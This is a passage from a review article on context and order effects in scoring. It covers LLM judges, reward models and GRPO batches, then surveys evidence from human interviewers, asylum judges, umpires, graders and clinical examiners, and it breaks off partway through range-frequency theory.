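# Context and order effects when AI judges score batches of candidate answers

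## How answers are scored together, and what can go wrong

A context effect is a change in a judge's score for one item caused by the other items the judge sees. An order effect is a change caused by the item's place in the sequence. Competition juries and teachers marking essays have long worried about these effects. The same worry now applies to artificial intelligence because developers use language models for much of their marking. These models grade other models' answers, filter training data, moderate comments and supply the rewards from which new models learn. They often receive several answers at once.

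### Judges and reward models

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text. To use one as an LLM judge, a developer writes a prompt with marking instructions, a question and one or more answers (the candidates), and asks for a score or a preference. An ordinary commercial model can do this without special training.

A reward model has a narrower job: its scores serve as the reward when another model is in training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard design. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its final internal state into a single number. One question and one answer go in, and one score comes out. The training data, however, consist of comparisons. For each question someone has marked one of two answers as the better, and training adjusts the scores until the formula

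$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

fits those choices as well as it can. Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the scores of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores enters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The standard reward model learns from pairs, then, but it scores each answer on its own.

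Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, call models of this sort discriminative. They call a reward model generative if it writes out a judgement in words, typically after reading two answers in one prompt. A generative reward model is hard to distinguish from an LLM judge and differs mostly in how its output is used.

### Three formats

Pointwise scoring gives each candidate a separate prompt. In pairwise scoring, two candidates share a prompt, and the judge either scores both or names the better one. In joint scoring, several candidates share a prompt, and the judge gives each one a score or rank. A candidate's neighbours are the other candidates in its prompt.

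The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a method "pointwise" if it gives each answer an individual score, even when the model reads several answers together. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) calls much the same arrangement "batched pointwise scoring". Both count as joint scoring here, because what matters for context effects is how many candidates share the prompt.

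When a reward model reads one answer per pass, other candidates cannot affect the score because they are never part of the input. Frohmann and colleagues state formally that with one candidate per prompt, the effect of order is zero by construction, and so is what they call the width effect, the gap between a candidate's average score in a shared prompt and its score alone. These effects are not guaranteed to be zero for a pairwise or joint judge. They may be small in practice, but that has to be measured.

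Even a pointwise score can change slightly depending on how the computer bundles separate prompts for processing. In *ChainCheck* (2026), adding new records changed how the scoring program bundled the old ones. The scores from one judge, Gemma-4-31B-it, then failed a reproducibility check that required a rank correlation of 0.999 with the earlier scores. The lowest correlation was 0.990. With identical bundles, the scores were exactly the same. No prompt contained text from another, so the changes came from the arithmetic.

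Some systems fall between the formats. Wang and colleagues explain that when developers use a generative reward model in training, the prompt usually holds one sampled answer and one reference answer. The prompt is pairwise, but the model compares every sampled answer with the same reference, so the sampled answers cannot affect one another's scores.

### Why developers put answers in one prompt

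Scoring answers together saves money because every request to a judge repeats the same instructions. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) calculates the savings for social scientists who use models to classify texts. Classifying 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 calls at one text and one variable per call. Putting 25 texts and all four variables in each prompt reduces this to 4,000 calls and cuts the cost by more than 80%. Frohmann and colleagues report that putting 20 documents in a prompt also cuts the delay per query by 45%. However, *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) tested batches of up to 64 queries and found that accuracy drops steeply once the batch grows too large.

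Pairwise scoring raises costs. Eight answers make 28 pairs, or 56 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Developers pay for this to tell similar answers apart, since separate scores tend to pile up on a few values. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 candidate answers in five formats. Yes-or-no verdicts left a tie for the top score in 77–78% of prompts, and a scale from 0 to 100 was only as informative as one with 7 to 12 equally used levels.

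*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pile-up of scores in machine translation, where judges that scored each translation alone often gave top marks to translations of quite different quality. Averaged over several test sets, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 56% of pairs correctly when it scored translations alone and 70% when it read the candidates together. The measure counts a tie as an error when one translation is actually better, so some of that gain probably comes from fewer ties.

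The evidence that scoring answers together allows finer comparison is less settled than the evidence that it lowers cost. Not every judge benefits from comparison. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, matched human preferences on one benchmark 90.5% of the time when it named the better of two answers, against 88.0% with pointwise scores. Prometheus-2-7B, a much smaller judge, did better with pointwise scores on a second benchmark, reaching 81.6% against at best 75.4% when it had to name a winner. When Gondara and colleagues trained 66 models on the answers that the different formats had selected, they could not detect a ranking among the formats.

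### How one answer reaches another's score

Most language models write from left to right, and each new word depends on everything before it. In joint scoring the prompt lists the candidates and the judge then writes its verdicts one after another. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, express the probability of the whole list of verdicts as

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

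where $x$ stands for all the texts in the prompt, $y_t$ for the verdict on the candidate in position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the verdicts already on the page. Influence can travel by two routes. The other candidates' texts can affect a verdict, which Xie and Alanwar call the text channel, and so can the verdicts that the judge has already written, the verdict channel. By the time a judge writes the twelfth verdict in a batch of 25, its input includes 24 other texts and eleven verdicts of its own. Only the first verdict escapes the verdict channel, and the text channel is open even there.

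Frohmann and colleagues keep earlier verdicts from influencing later ones by not letting the model write any grades. They append an answer form with the same placeholder grade in every position, then read the probability the model assigns to each possible grade at each position. The candidate answers still share a prompt, so their texts can still affect one another's grades.

Asking the judge to be fair doesn't guarantee that it will be, either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a well-known judging prompt from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation. The prompt tells the model to avoid position bias and ignore the order of the two answers, but the model still receives them in a particular order, which can still affect its judgment.

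Xie and Alanwar give the example of a school science student who wrote, correctly, that an organism's optimum condition lies in its range of tolerance. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, graded this answer alone as correct, with a probability of 0.97. In one random batch of 25, it graded the answer as partly correct, with a probability that rounds to 1.00. It graded the answer as partly correct again in a second batch (0.85) and as correct in a third (1.00). Renaming the item labels or rewording the instructions did not change the verdict in the first batch. We can't tell from one answer how common this is, but the example shows that a judge's high stated confidence does not guarantee the same verdict in a different batch.

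### Slot, order and membership

Those three batches differed in several ways at once, so the example doesn't show which difference mattered. Batches can differ in a candidate's slot (its position in the prompt), the order of its neighbours, and membership (which candidates share the prompt, regardless of order).

Suppose a judge reads three of four essays, A, B, C and D, at a time, starting with the order B, C, A. Changing this to C, B, A keeps A in third place and changes only the order of its neighbours. Changing the original order to A, B, C moves A to first place but keeps B ahead of C. Changing it to D, C, A replaces B with D, so the batch has different members. In a pairwise prompt, each essay has only one neighbour, so swapping the two changes only their positions.

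The effects of slot and order call for different treatment from the effect of membership, meaning which essays are in the batch. A developer can shrink the first two by scoring the same essays in many orders and averaging the results. But reshuffling essays A, B and C never adds essay D to the batch, and Xie and Alanwar prove that the main effect of membership remains after any number of reshuffles.

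### Contrast and assimilation

Suppose the judge, reading each essay alone, scores A at 7 out of 10, B at 9, C at 5 and D at 3. In a contrast effect, a strong neighbour lowers a candidate's score and a weak one raises it, so A might get 6 next to B and 8 next to D. In an assimilation effect, the score moves towards the neighbour's, so A might get 8 next to B and 6 next to D.

A lower score next to a strong neighbour can be a correction. Essay B may get a fact right that A gets wrong, so the judge notices an error it missed when it read A alone and rightly lowers A's score from 7 to 6. Yang and colleagues count this among the main benefits of joint scoring, since a fluent mistranslation is easier to spot beside a good translation. The drop alone doesn't show whether it is a correction or a mistake. To tell which, a researcher needs an outside standard, such as a trusted human grade, or a neighbour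 that carries no information about A, such as an essay on an unrelated subject.

### Scores, rankings and decisions

A changed score may or may not change the ranking, which essays pass, or which essay wins. If the pass mark is 7 and contrast with B lowers A's score from 7 to 6, A now fails, although the ranking is still B, A, C, D. If the judge instead reads the essays in two pairs, A with B and C with D, and the contrast effect is somewhat stronger, A could fall to 5.5 and C rise to 6. C would then rank above A, but B would still win if the only purpose was to find the best essay.

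The important thing, then, is how the scores are used. Frohmann and colleagues consider a cutoff that admits documents to a review queue, a second model that answers questions using the few highest-scoring documents, and a procedure that picks one good and one bad answer as training data for another model. Two judges can rank candidates about equally well but differ in how often shuffling the candidates changes these outcomes. The flip rate is the share of decisions that change when only the order or the neighbours change.

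Context can flip many decisions even when it barely changes the scores. Xie and Alanwar calculate the flip rate for scores that follow a bell curve with the cutoff in the middle. If context accounts for 1% of the variance in scores, 4.5% of decisions differ between two contexts; if it accounts for 10%, 14.4% differ. Flips grow roughly with the square root of the variance because variance is measured in squared units, while a decision depends on the unsquared distance between a score and the cutoff. An average over many scores can therefore suggest that context has little effect even when a fair number of candidates get a different result.

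### Group-relative training

Training a model can also involve comparing answers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those with high rewards. Whether a reward counts as high depends on a baseline. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model to predict the expected reward and uses that prediction as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model and compares each answer's reward with the rewards for other answers to the same question.

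For each question the model in training samples a group of $G$ answers, also called rollouts; the original experiments used 64. A reward model scores them, which gives the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The group-relative advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

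If the four essays were a group, with rewards of 7, 9, 5 and 3, the mean would be 6 and the standard deviation about 2.24. The advantages would be +0.45, +1.34, −0.45 and −1.34. Training would discourage essay C for its score of 5, but would encourage it for the same score in a group with a mean below 5. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages would be +1, +3, −1 and −3. If all four essays had the same score, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question, which gives developers another reason to let a judge compare the answers directly. According to *RankBuffer* (2026), most methods that train models on open-ended tasks with a marking scheme still score each rollout separately, but several recent ones rank the rollouts against each other.

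Under GRPO, an answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group, even when the reward model reads each answer separately. This comparison is deliberate, and anyone can check the arithmetic. When a judge reads several answers together, the other answers can also affect the score it gives each one, and GRPO's formula has no term that separates this effect from the deliberate comparison.

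## Field records of human judges who see candidates in sequence

Interviewers, asylum judges and teachers usually assess one candidate at a time, as in pointwise scoring. Unlike a language model given a fresh prompt, they remember the previous candidate, who can therefore affect the next one's score even though the two are not presented together. Several institutions have kept records detailed enough to measure this effect. How useful a record is depends largely on how the order was decided, because only a nearly random order lets us separate the effect of a strong previous candidate from the habits of whoever drew up the schedule.

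### Interviews for a study grant

The most informative record comes from a German programme that awards government-funded grants to university students. *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024) analyses 29,466 interviews with 14,733 first-year students at 312 selection workshops. At each two-day workshop, each of eight evaluators interviews twelve candidates and rates them from 1 to 10, where 8 or more counts as a yes vote. The workshops have no quota, and evaluators settle their ratings only after they have met everyone.

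The organisers assign ID numbers to candidates and evaluators more or less at random, apart from balancing the groups by gender. A fixed timetable then assigns interview slots by number. Radbruch and Schiprowski checked whether strong candidates tended to follow strong or weak ones and found no sign of either.

They also needed a measure of each candidate's quality that didn't come from the evaluator under study. Every candidate receives three ratings from three different evaluators, two after interviews and one after a group discussion. To measure a neighbour's quality, Radbruch and Schiprowski averaged the two ratings that the other evaluators gave. Those evaluators had met the neighbour in different company, so any context effects in their ratings should be unrelated to the ones under study. In simplified form, the regression is

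$$Y_t = \beta_k Q_{t+k} + \gamma Q_t + \pi \bar{Q} + \text{controls}$$

where $Y_t$ is the rating of the candidate in slot $t$, $Q_t$ is that candidate's own quality according to the other evaluators, $Q_{t+k}$ is the quality of the candidate $k$ slots later (or earlier, if $k$ is negative), and $\bar{Q}$ is the average quality of everyone else in the sequence. A negative $\beta_k$ means contrast.

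Candidates tended to get lower ratings when their neighbours in the sequence were better, even neighbours the evaluator met afterwards, so evaluators evidently revised earlier ratings after later interviews. The candidate immediately before had about three times as much influence as the average other candidate. When that person was one standard deviation better, the next candidate's rating fell by about a quarter as much as it would have if the next candidate had been one standard deviation worse. The measure of quality is noisy (it correlates at only 0.36 with the remaining rating), but this ratio stayed between 0.18 and 0.28 when Radbruch and Schiprowski used other measures.

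Evaluators voted yes in 37% of interviews. A yes for one candidate lowered the next candidate's chance of a yes by about 6 percentage points and moved that next candidate down 0.4 places in the evaluator's ranking of twelve. Each candidate has two interviews and so two predecessors. One more yes vote among those predecessors cut the candidate's chance of a grant by 4.3 percentage points, from an average of 25%. An earlier version of the study, Radbruch and Schiprowski (2021), estimated that if every evaluator had compared candidates with an objective standard, about 15% of candidates would have received a different rating and about 8% of evaluators would have ranked someone else first.

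A second dataset in the 2024 version covers 8,423 job interviews at a large consulting company, where trained consultants usually see three candidates in a day. A recommendation to hire one candidate lowered the next one's chance of a recommendation by 13 percentage points, against an average of 31%. In the grant interviews, the effect of the previous vote shrank from about 10 points in slots 2 and 3 to about 3 points in slots 10 to 12. The larger effect among the consultants fits this pattern, because their interviews all fall early in a sequence, where the effect is strongest.

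Experience from earlier sequences didn't reduce the effect. Evaluators who had attended several workshops showed the same effect as newcomers, and neither interviewer training nor age reduced it. A break of an hour or more between interviews roughly halved the effect, and after a night's sleep it was close to zero.

### Why the previous candidate matters most

Radbruch and Schiprowski explain the pattern by associative recall, the tendency of a present experience to bring back past experiences that resemble it. Resemblance here includes closeness in time. In their model, the evaluator's valuation of a candidate is

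$$V_t = q_t + \sigma\,(q_t - n_t)$$

where $q_t$ is the quality the evaluator perceives, $n_t$ is a benchmark, and $\sigma$ is a weight that grows with the gap between them. The benchmark is an average of the candidates the evaluator has already met, and those most similar to the present one count most.

Suppose an evaluator has seen two candidates, of quality 9 and 5, and now sees one of quality 7. If the stronger earlier candidate has three times the weight of the weaker one, the benchmark is 8, and with $\sigma$ at 0.5 the evaluator judges the new candidate to be a 6.5. If the weights are reversed, the benchmark drops to 6 and the evaluator judges the same candidate to be a 7.5.

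Because the model's weights must add up to one, giving more weight to one memory should leave less for the others. Simple forgetting would not have this effect. To test the prediction, Radbruch and Schiprowski compared pairs of interviews that were all 45 to 90 minutes apart, where the evaluator had seen either nobody or one other candidate in between. The earlier vote had a clearly stronger effect when the evaluator had seen nobody in between.

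The effect of similarity was also relative. The grant data record gender, migration background, field of study and whether the candidate's parents went to university. A yes vote for the previous candidate left the present candidate about 8 points worse off when the previous candidate resembled the present one more than the candidate before that did, and about 2 points worse off when the previous candidate was the less similar of the two. So an evaluator who sees two engineers in a row seems to compare them more than an engineer and a historian, but less so if another engineer came just before them.

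I trust the size of the effect more than the memory explanation. The evaluators' votes are on record and the order of candidates was largely random, but nobody observed what the evaluators remembered. The model fitted the data worse without associative recall, which supports the memory explanation, but many other models remain untested.

### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

Successive decisions are also negatively correlated outside interviews. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied three professions. The first was US asylum judges, 357 of whom made 150,357 decisions between 1985 and 2013. Each court assigns cases to its judges at random, and the judges take them in order of filing. After granting asylum, a judge was 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant it in the next case, compared with an average grant rate of 29%.

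That figure applies only to a narrow subset of cases. In the full sample the difference was only 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.3. It rose to 1.1 points when Chen and colleagues excluded judges who grant or deny asylum to nearly all applicants of a given kind, and to 3.3 when they also required both cases to fall on the same day and to have been started by the same side (the applicant or the government). Each restriction is reasonable, but a reader who sees only the last number will overestimate how much order matters in a typical asylum case. Within the narrow subset, the effect was about three times as large when both applicants had the same nationality, much like the similarity effect in the grant interviews.

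The main threat to validity is that the merits of successive cases might be related. For instance, a court may receive many strong claims at once because of a war. But this would make grants cluster together, which would tend to hide the effect rather than create it. We also can't tell from the court records which decisions were wrong.

Chicago Booth's *What's Next, Heads or Tails?* describes an experiment in India with 188 loan officers, who averaged ten years in banking. The officers reviewed old applications in random order, six to a session, and the experimenters knew which loans had performed. When officers earned a flat 20 rupees for every approval, whether the loan was good or bad, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan after approving the previous one. Among officers with middling approval rates, the difference was 23 percentage points. When pay depended on accuracy,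 the effect in the whole sample was close to zero.

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015), an earlier presentation of the work, explains that each session contained four good (performing) loans and two bad ones. After a good file, three of the remaining five are good, compared with four of five after a bad file. A good file is therefore more likely after a bad one, and even an officer who judged every file correctly would seem to be avoiding streaks. The officers approved 78% of the good loans and 62% of the bad ones, and at those rates the mix of loans would produce a difference of only about half a point. Controlling for the true quality of the current loan reduced the estimate from 8.1 points to 7.1.

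The baseball sample is larger still, with 1.5 million pitches between 2008 and 2012 at which the batter did not swing and the umpire had to call a strike or a ball (*The Gambler's Fallacy*, NBER, 2016). Umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one. The order of pitches is not random, since pitchers react to the last call, but cameras record where each pitch went, so Chen and colleagues could compare calls on pitches in the same place. They also found that pitchers aimed closer to the centre of the strike zone after a called strike, which should make a second strike more likely.

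The effect was concentrated in hard calls, at 3.5 points for pitches within an inch and a half of the edge of the strike zone and 0.2 points for obvious pitches. It was at least as strong after calls that were obvious and correct, which suggests that umpires were not just making up for a doubtful call against one team.

### MBA interviews

Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, compared each applicant's score with the average score earlier that day instead of the last candidate's score. They used records of 9,323 interviews by 31 interviewers at an American business school. The interviewers saw an average of 4.5 applicants a day and scored each from 1 to 5. When the average score earlier in the day was 0.75 points higher (one standard deviation), the next applicant's score was about 0.075 points lower. To make up for that, an applicant would have needed 30 more points on the GMAT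 admission test or 23 more months of work experience.

The interview order was not randomized. If the admissions office had tended to schedule weak applicants after strong ones, the scores would show the same pattern without any bias. Simonsohn and Gino tested this by using the day's earlier scores to predict the next applicant's GMAT result and work experience, which the interviewer could not have influenced. The relationships were small, positive and not statistically significant. This makes scheduling a less likely explanation, though an applicant can be weak in ways that neither measure captures.

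In 2023, other papers by Gino came under suspicion of data fabrication, which Gino denies, and co-authors began to review their joint work. Simonsohn reported on Many Co-Authors (2023), a website for these reviews, that Gino had supplied the interview files by email. A partial check of the files found no sign of tampering, but the university no longer had access to the original records. The larger German study also found that the average quality of the other candidates matters, so few conclusions now depend on this dataset alone.

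### Marking in alphabetical order

The largest record concerns the effect of a candidate's position in the sequence more than the effect of adjacent candidates. Canvas, a widely used university course management system, presents students' work to graders in order of surname by default. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) found that work graded later received lower marks and more negative, less polite comments. They compared students who had the same assignment and grader, and adjusted for sex, ethnicity and overall grades.

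Surnames are related to ethnicity and family background, and the adjustments may not remove every difference between students. The most convincing evidence for an order effect comes from graders who worked from Z to A, who gave lower marks to students early in the alphabet. It is hard to see how hidden differences between students could reverse with the grading order.

FOX 7 Austin's *Study finds lower grades given to students with surnames later* reports a small grade gap, 0.6 points out of 100, between students whose surnames start with the first five letters of the alphabet and those whose surnames start with the last few. Georgetown University's *Unintended Consequences of Order of Grading* reports a larger gap of 3 to 4 points based on students' actual place in the grading order. The two findings are compatible because a surname determines a student's place only when the grader works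 alphabetically.

Marks could decline steadily over the pile without any comparison between students, because graders may get tired or irritable. Pei and colleagues argue that the quality of grading falls too, since students whose work was graded later asked for a regrade more often. But students with lower marks have more reason to complain anyway, so the requests are weak evidence that quality falls.

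### Contests and sport

Later performers tend to do better in music and skating contests. In *Save the Last Dance for Me*, Wändi Bruine de Bruin (2005) found this pattern both in the Eurovision Song Contest, where juries gave their scores after the last song, and in figure-skating championships, where judges scored each skater immediately after the performance. Juries that wait until the end may forget the early songs, but this can't be the whole explanation if later skaters also have an advantage.

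Skating championships drew lots for the order of the first round but based the order of the second on the results of the first. A skater who gained from a late slot in the first round could therefore earn another late slot in the second. At Eurovision, producers have arranged most of the running order since 2013. If they put promising songs late in the show, late songs will do well even with perfectly fair juries.

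Studies of sports judging disagree about whether one performance affects the score of the next. Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic Medals as Fruits of Comparison?*, reported assimilation at the 2004 Olympics, with gymnasts' scores pulled toward the score of the gymnast before them. Kurt Rotthoff (2015) found no order effects in elite gymnastics. Robin Kramer (2017) found contrast in synchronized diving at the 2012 and 2016 Olympics, with scores pushed away from the score of the previous pair's dive.

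The sports may really differ, but their running orders differ too. In team gymnastics, coaches traditionally send out their weaker gymnasts first and their best last. Suppose four teammates deserve 13.0, 13.5, 14.0 and 14.5 and perform in that order before a fair panel. High scores will follow high scores, and someone who looked only at neighbouring scores would conclude that the panel assimilates. To find real assimilation, a researcher has to know what each routine deserved, but the panel's score is usually the best available measure of that.

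### How a fair judge can appear biased

Coaches' tactics and differences between judges both create false assimilation. A generous judge gives high scores to everyone, so when scores from generous and harsh judges are pooled, successive scores will be positively correlated even if context affects none of the judges.

The obvious correction is to subtract each judge's average score, but this introduces an error in the opposite direction. Scores measured from their own average must sum to zero, so if one is above it, the others are on average below. For a fair judge with $n$ scores in random order, the expected correlation between any two of them after the subtraction is

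$$-\frac{1}{n-1}$$

With three interviews, this comes to −0.5, which looks like a large contrast effect. With twelve it is −0.09, and with 300 it is negligible. The same formula gives the correlation between two items drawn at random from a fixed set of $n$, which is why the quality of successive loan files in the Indian experiment had a correlation of −0.2.

The better field studies account for each judge's leniency in different ways. For the consultants, who see only three candidates a day, Radbruch and Schiprowski measured leniency over all of an interviewer's decisions in a year. Chen and colleagues mainly measured it from a judge's decisions other than the current one, because they expected a separate adjustment for each judge to exaggerate the effect. Simonsohn and Gino did adjust for each interviewer, but their interviewers had conducted about 300 interviews each. They also shuffled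 the interviews 100 times and repeated the analysis. The average coefficient was −0.002 in the shuffled data and −0.088 in the real data.

### Contrast or expectation?

Even when cases arrive in random order, it can be unclear why one decision affects the next, because the gambler's fallacy and a contrast effect would both produce too many noes after a yes. Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that chance avoids streaks. It leads a judge who has just seen a strong case to expect a weaker one next and to read that case accordingly. In a contrast effect, the judge has no such expectation and compares the two cases only after seeing both.

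Researchers can distinguish contrast from an expectation that yes and no will alternate by testing whether the previous case's quality still matters after controlling for the previous decision. An emphatic yes should produce more contrast than a narrow yes, but both should have the same effect on someone who merely expects alternation. Chen and colleagues found no additional negative effect of quality for asylum judges and loan officers, while Radbruch and Schiprowski did find one in their interviews. The disagreement may come from measurement, since Chen and colleagues had to estimate the quality of an asylum case from the applicant's characteristics. They acknowledge that they can't rule out contrast.

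Another test is whether judges are especially reluctant to say yes a third time in a row, as we would expect if they underestimate how often streaks occur by chance. Compared with their decisions after two denials, asylum judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after two grants and 3.7 points less likely after a denial and then a grant, but the difference between these two figures was not statistically significant. In the interviews for grants and jobs, two earlier yes votes had no more effect than their separate effects combined.

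The evidence from subscores for particular skills is mixed. At the consulting company, a predecessor's higher cognitive ability lowered the next candidate's cognitive score more than a predecessor's better social skills did, as one would expect if interviewers compare candidates skill by skill. Simonsohn and Gino found no significant effect on any of their five subscores and took this as evidence against contrast. They prefer an explanation they call narrow bracketing, in which interviewers try to keep each day's scores close to the distribution they expect over the whole year. But their estimate was −0.051 for the average of the subscores and −0.088 for the overall score, and with only 31 interviewers, that difference is too small to support much of a conclusion.

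Their other evidence is that the effect of the day's average grew as the day went on, as if interviewers were trying to even out their scores before it ended. In the German data, the previous candidate's influence shrank over the sequence. The same interviewer could show both patterns, because the previous candidate makes up a smaller share of the day's average by the tenth interview than by the second.

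Whether the shift is a mistake also depends partly on its cause. Some response to the other candidates may be reasonable, since an evaluator who meets twelve strong students learns something about the standard. But if the order is random, a candidate's place in it is unrelated to merit, so any extra influence from the previous candidate can't be a correction. The loan and baseball data do show errors, because the right answers are known. Finding out whether such errors begin as an expectation or as a comparison would require asking judges what they expect before they see the next candidate, and none of these records includes that.

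## Experiments on human judges and the theories of relative judgement

Researchers using field records have to estimate how good each neighbouring performance was, and often have to account for who set the order. An experimenter can control both by showing every judge the same filmed performance and varying only what comes before it. Any difference in the average score beyond chance must then come from the context.

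### Doctors who have just watched other doctors

The best-known experiments of this kind come from medical training. In the mini-CEX (Mini Clinical Evaluation Exercise), a senior doctor watches a trainee with a patient and scores the encounter. For a 2012 study in *JAMA*, Peter Yeates, Kevin Eva and colleagues recruited 41 senior physicians from England and Wales who had experience with this assessment, and had them score videos of trainees. According to the UBC News article *Examiners tend to grade relative to work already seen* (2012), the trainees followed scripts written to make each performance good, borderline or poor.

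The researchers randomly assigned 20 physicians to score three good performances and 21 to score three poor ones. All 41 then scored the same three borderline performances on a scale from 1 to 6, where 3 means borderline. The average score was 2.7 from physicians who had seen good performances and 3.4 from those who had seen poor ones, a difference of 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 1.07). Physicians who had seen good performances gave failing scores in 33 of 60 assessments and passing scores in 5. Those who had seen poor performances gave failing scores in 15 of 63 and passing scores in 25.

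This is a contrast effect, but no group saw the borderline videos first, so we can't tell whether the good trainees lowered the scores, the poor ones raised them, or both. Yeates, Cardell and colleagues (2015), in *Relatively speaking*, supplied this baseline by showing 61 clinicians a good, a borderline and a poor performance in three different orders, so that each video came first for one group. The good video scored 4.36 when it came first and 5.01 straight after the poor one. The borderline video scored 3.55 when it came first and 2.96 straight after the good one. A single preceding performance was therefore enough to shift a score, and the effect seemed to work in both directions. The full set of scores suggested that clinicians compared each trainee with an average of the recent ones.

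The poor video showed no clear effect. Given the other two pairings, it must have followed the borderline video, which is closer to it in quality than the good video is.

*'You're certainly relatively competent'* (Yeates, O'Neill and colleagues, 2013) reports an earlier experiment in which one group of senior doctors watched trainees in descending order of skill and another watched the same trainees in ascending order. The average score was 2.97 in the descending group and 3.50 in the ascending group. The doctors also estimated what percentage of other first-year doctors would do better on the same task. This estimate was 57% in the descending group and 43% in the ascending group, even though the doctors could have drawn on years of experience to make it. The doctors' confidence in their ratings was unrelated to the size of the effect, so asking judges how sure they are would not reveal which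 scores to distrust.

### Do judges see something different, or only use the scale differently?

In the 2015 experiment, the tone of the physicians' written feedback shifted along with their scores. This suggests that the conditions changed how physicians saw the same borderline performance, and not only the number they gave it.

Gingerich, Schokking and Yeates, in *Comparatively salient*, went back to these comments to see whether their content had changed too. They asked 45 people, mostly health professionals and students, to sort the comments by similarity without knowing which video had come before. When the borderline trainee came first, most clinicians described a reasonably thorough patient history. After watching the good trainee, who had taken a detailed history, only one did, and more criticised the borderline trainee for disorganised, closed questions. Comments on the good trainee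 were more often wholly complimentary after clinicians had watched the poor one. The content of comments on the poor video did not clearly change, and neither had its scores.

The previous trainee seems to affect what a judge notices, although the comments are an imperfect record of what the clinicians noticed because they were meant as feedback to the trainee. All three trainees saw the same patient, so some of the shift in scores could be a correction. Gingerich and colleagues leave open whether the changed comments give better or worse information.

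### A real examination without contrast

Contrast effects appear less consistently outside these experiments. Yeates, Moreau and Eva (2015), in *Are Examiners' Judgments in OSCE-Style Assessments Influenced by Contrast Effects?*, found them in the records of two high-stakes assessments, where the preceding scores explained up to 11% of the variance. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, did not find them in a third-year clinical exam at Keele University, where examiners scored filmed students between live ones. Some examiners saw a given video early and others saw it late, and the live students they saw before it happened to be stronger for some examiners than for others.

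On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.5 after stronger students and 18.9 after weaker ones. A contrast effect would have gone the other way, but the difference was well within chance. Position did matter, with the average falling from 19.9 in the first eight slots to 18.6 later. The drop was only 1.3 points, but nearly a quarter of all performances in the exam were close enough to the pass mark for it to change the result. Even this finding is tentative, because the full set of exam scores, most of them for live students, showed no significant decline.

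The preceding students may have been too ordinary to produce an effect. They averaged 3 to 4 points above or below the video, and were good or failing in absolute terms only about a third of the time. The examiners also knew the correct diagnosis and had marking prompts written for each task, while in the mini-CEX they had only a general scale. Either difference could explain the missing effect, and the exam data can't separate them.

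### Essay markers who move towards the previous score

Early experiments on essay marking found contrast effects. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) describes one in which college students gave the same mediocre essays higher scores when they followed poor essays than when they followed good ones. Hughes and Keeling found contrast in 1984 even when markers had model essays to consult, according to a bibliography entry quoted by RayS (2011) in *Research*.

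Trained markers at work show the reverse. According to Zhao and colleagues, Attali (2011) found that professional raters' scores on a large standardised test moved towards the previous ones. The effect was smaller when more time passed between essays. Davis (2014) also found small positive correlations between the scores that raters gave to successive test takers.

Zhao and colleagues had a much larger dataset of 146,727 scores that 88 raters gave to 67,500 English essays in a Chinese university entrance exam. A computer distributed the essays at random, and at least two raters scored each one out of 20. Their model predicted each score from the student's results on other parts of the test, the rater's general leniency, and the share of that rater's previous nine scores that were high (16 or more). If all nine were high, the next score was 1.79 points higher than if none were, but nine high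 scores in a row hardly ever happened. A more ordinary difference, four of the nine being high instead of one, added 0.59 points, or 13% of a standard deviation.

The effect ranged from almost zero to 4.5 points across individual raters. It was weaker among experienced raters, unlike in the German grant interviews, and stronger among raters who often disagreed with their colleagues.

Random distribution rules out runs of good essays as the explanation, but not a change in the rater. If a rater marks generously in the morning and harshly by late afternoon, high scores will cluster together even if no essay affects the next, and scores given further apart in time will resemble each other less, as Attali found. Zhao and colleagues judged that successive errors in their model were close enough to independent, but that check could easily miss a slow drift. The essay data are therefore weaker evidence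 for assimilation than the *JAMA* experiment is for contrast.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early experiments found contrast because their markers were untrained and scored only a few essays. Training can't fully explain this, since the physicians were experienced too. But the physicians saw three performances in a row from one extreme, while a rater in a large exam sees a random mixture of essays on one topic and has to work fast.

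### Range-frequency theory

Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory (1965) gives a simple reason for contrast. A judge who has to place something on a scale considers where it falls between the worst and best items in mind, and also how many of those items it beats. For item $i$ among $N$ items, the two parts are

$$R_i = \frac{S_i - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}, \qquad F_i = \frac{k_i - 1}{N - 1}$$

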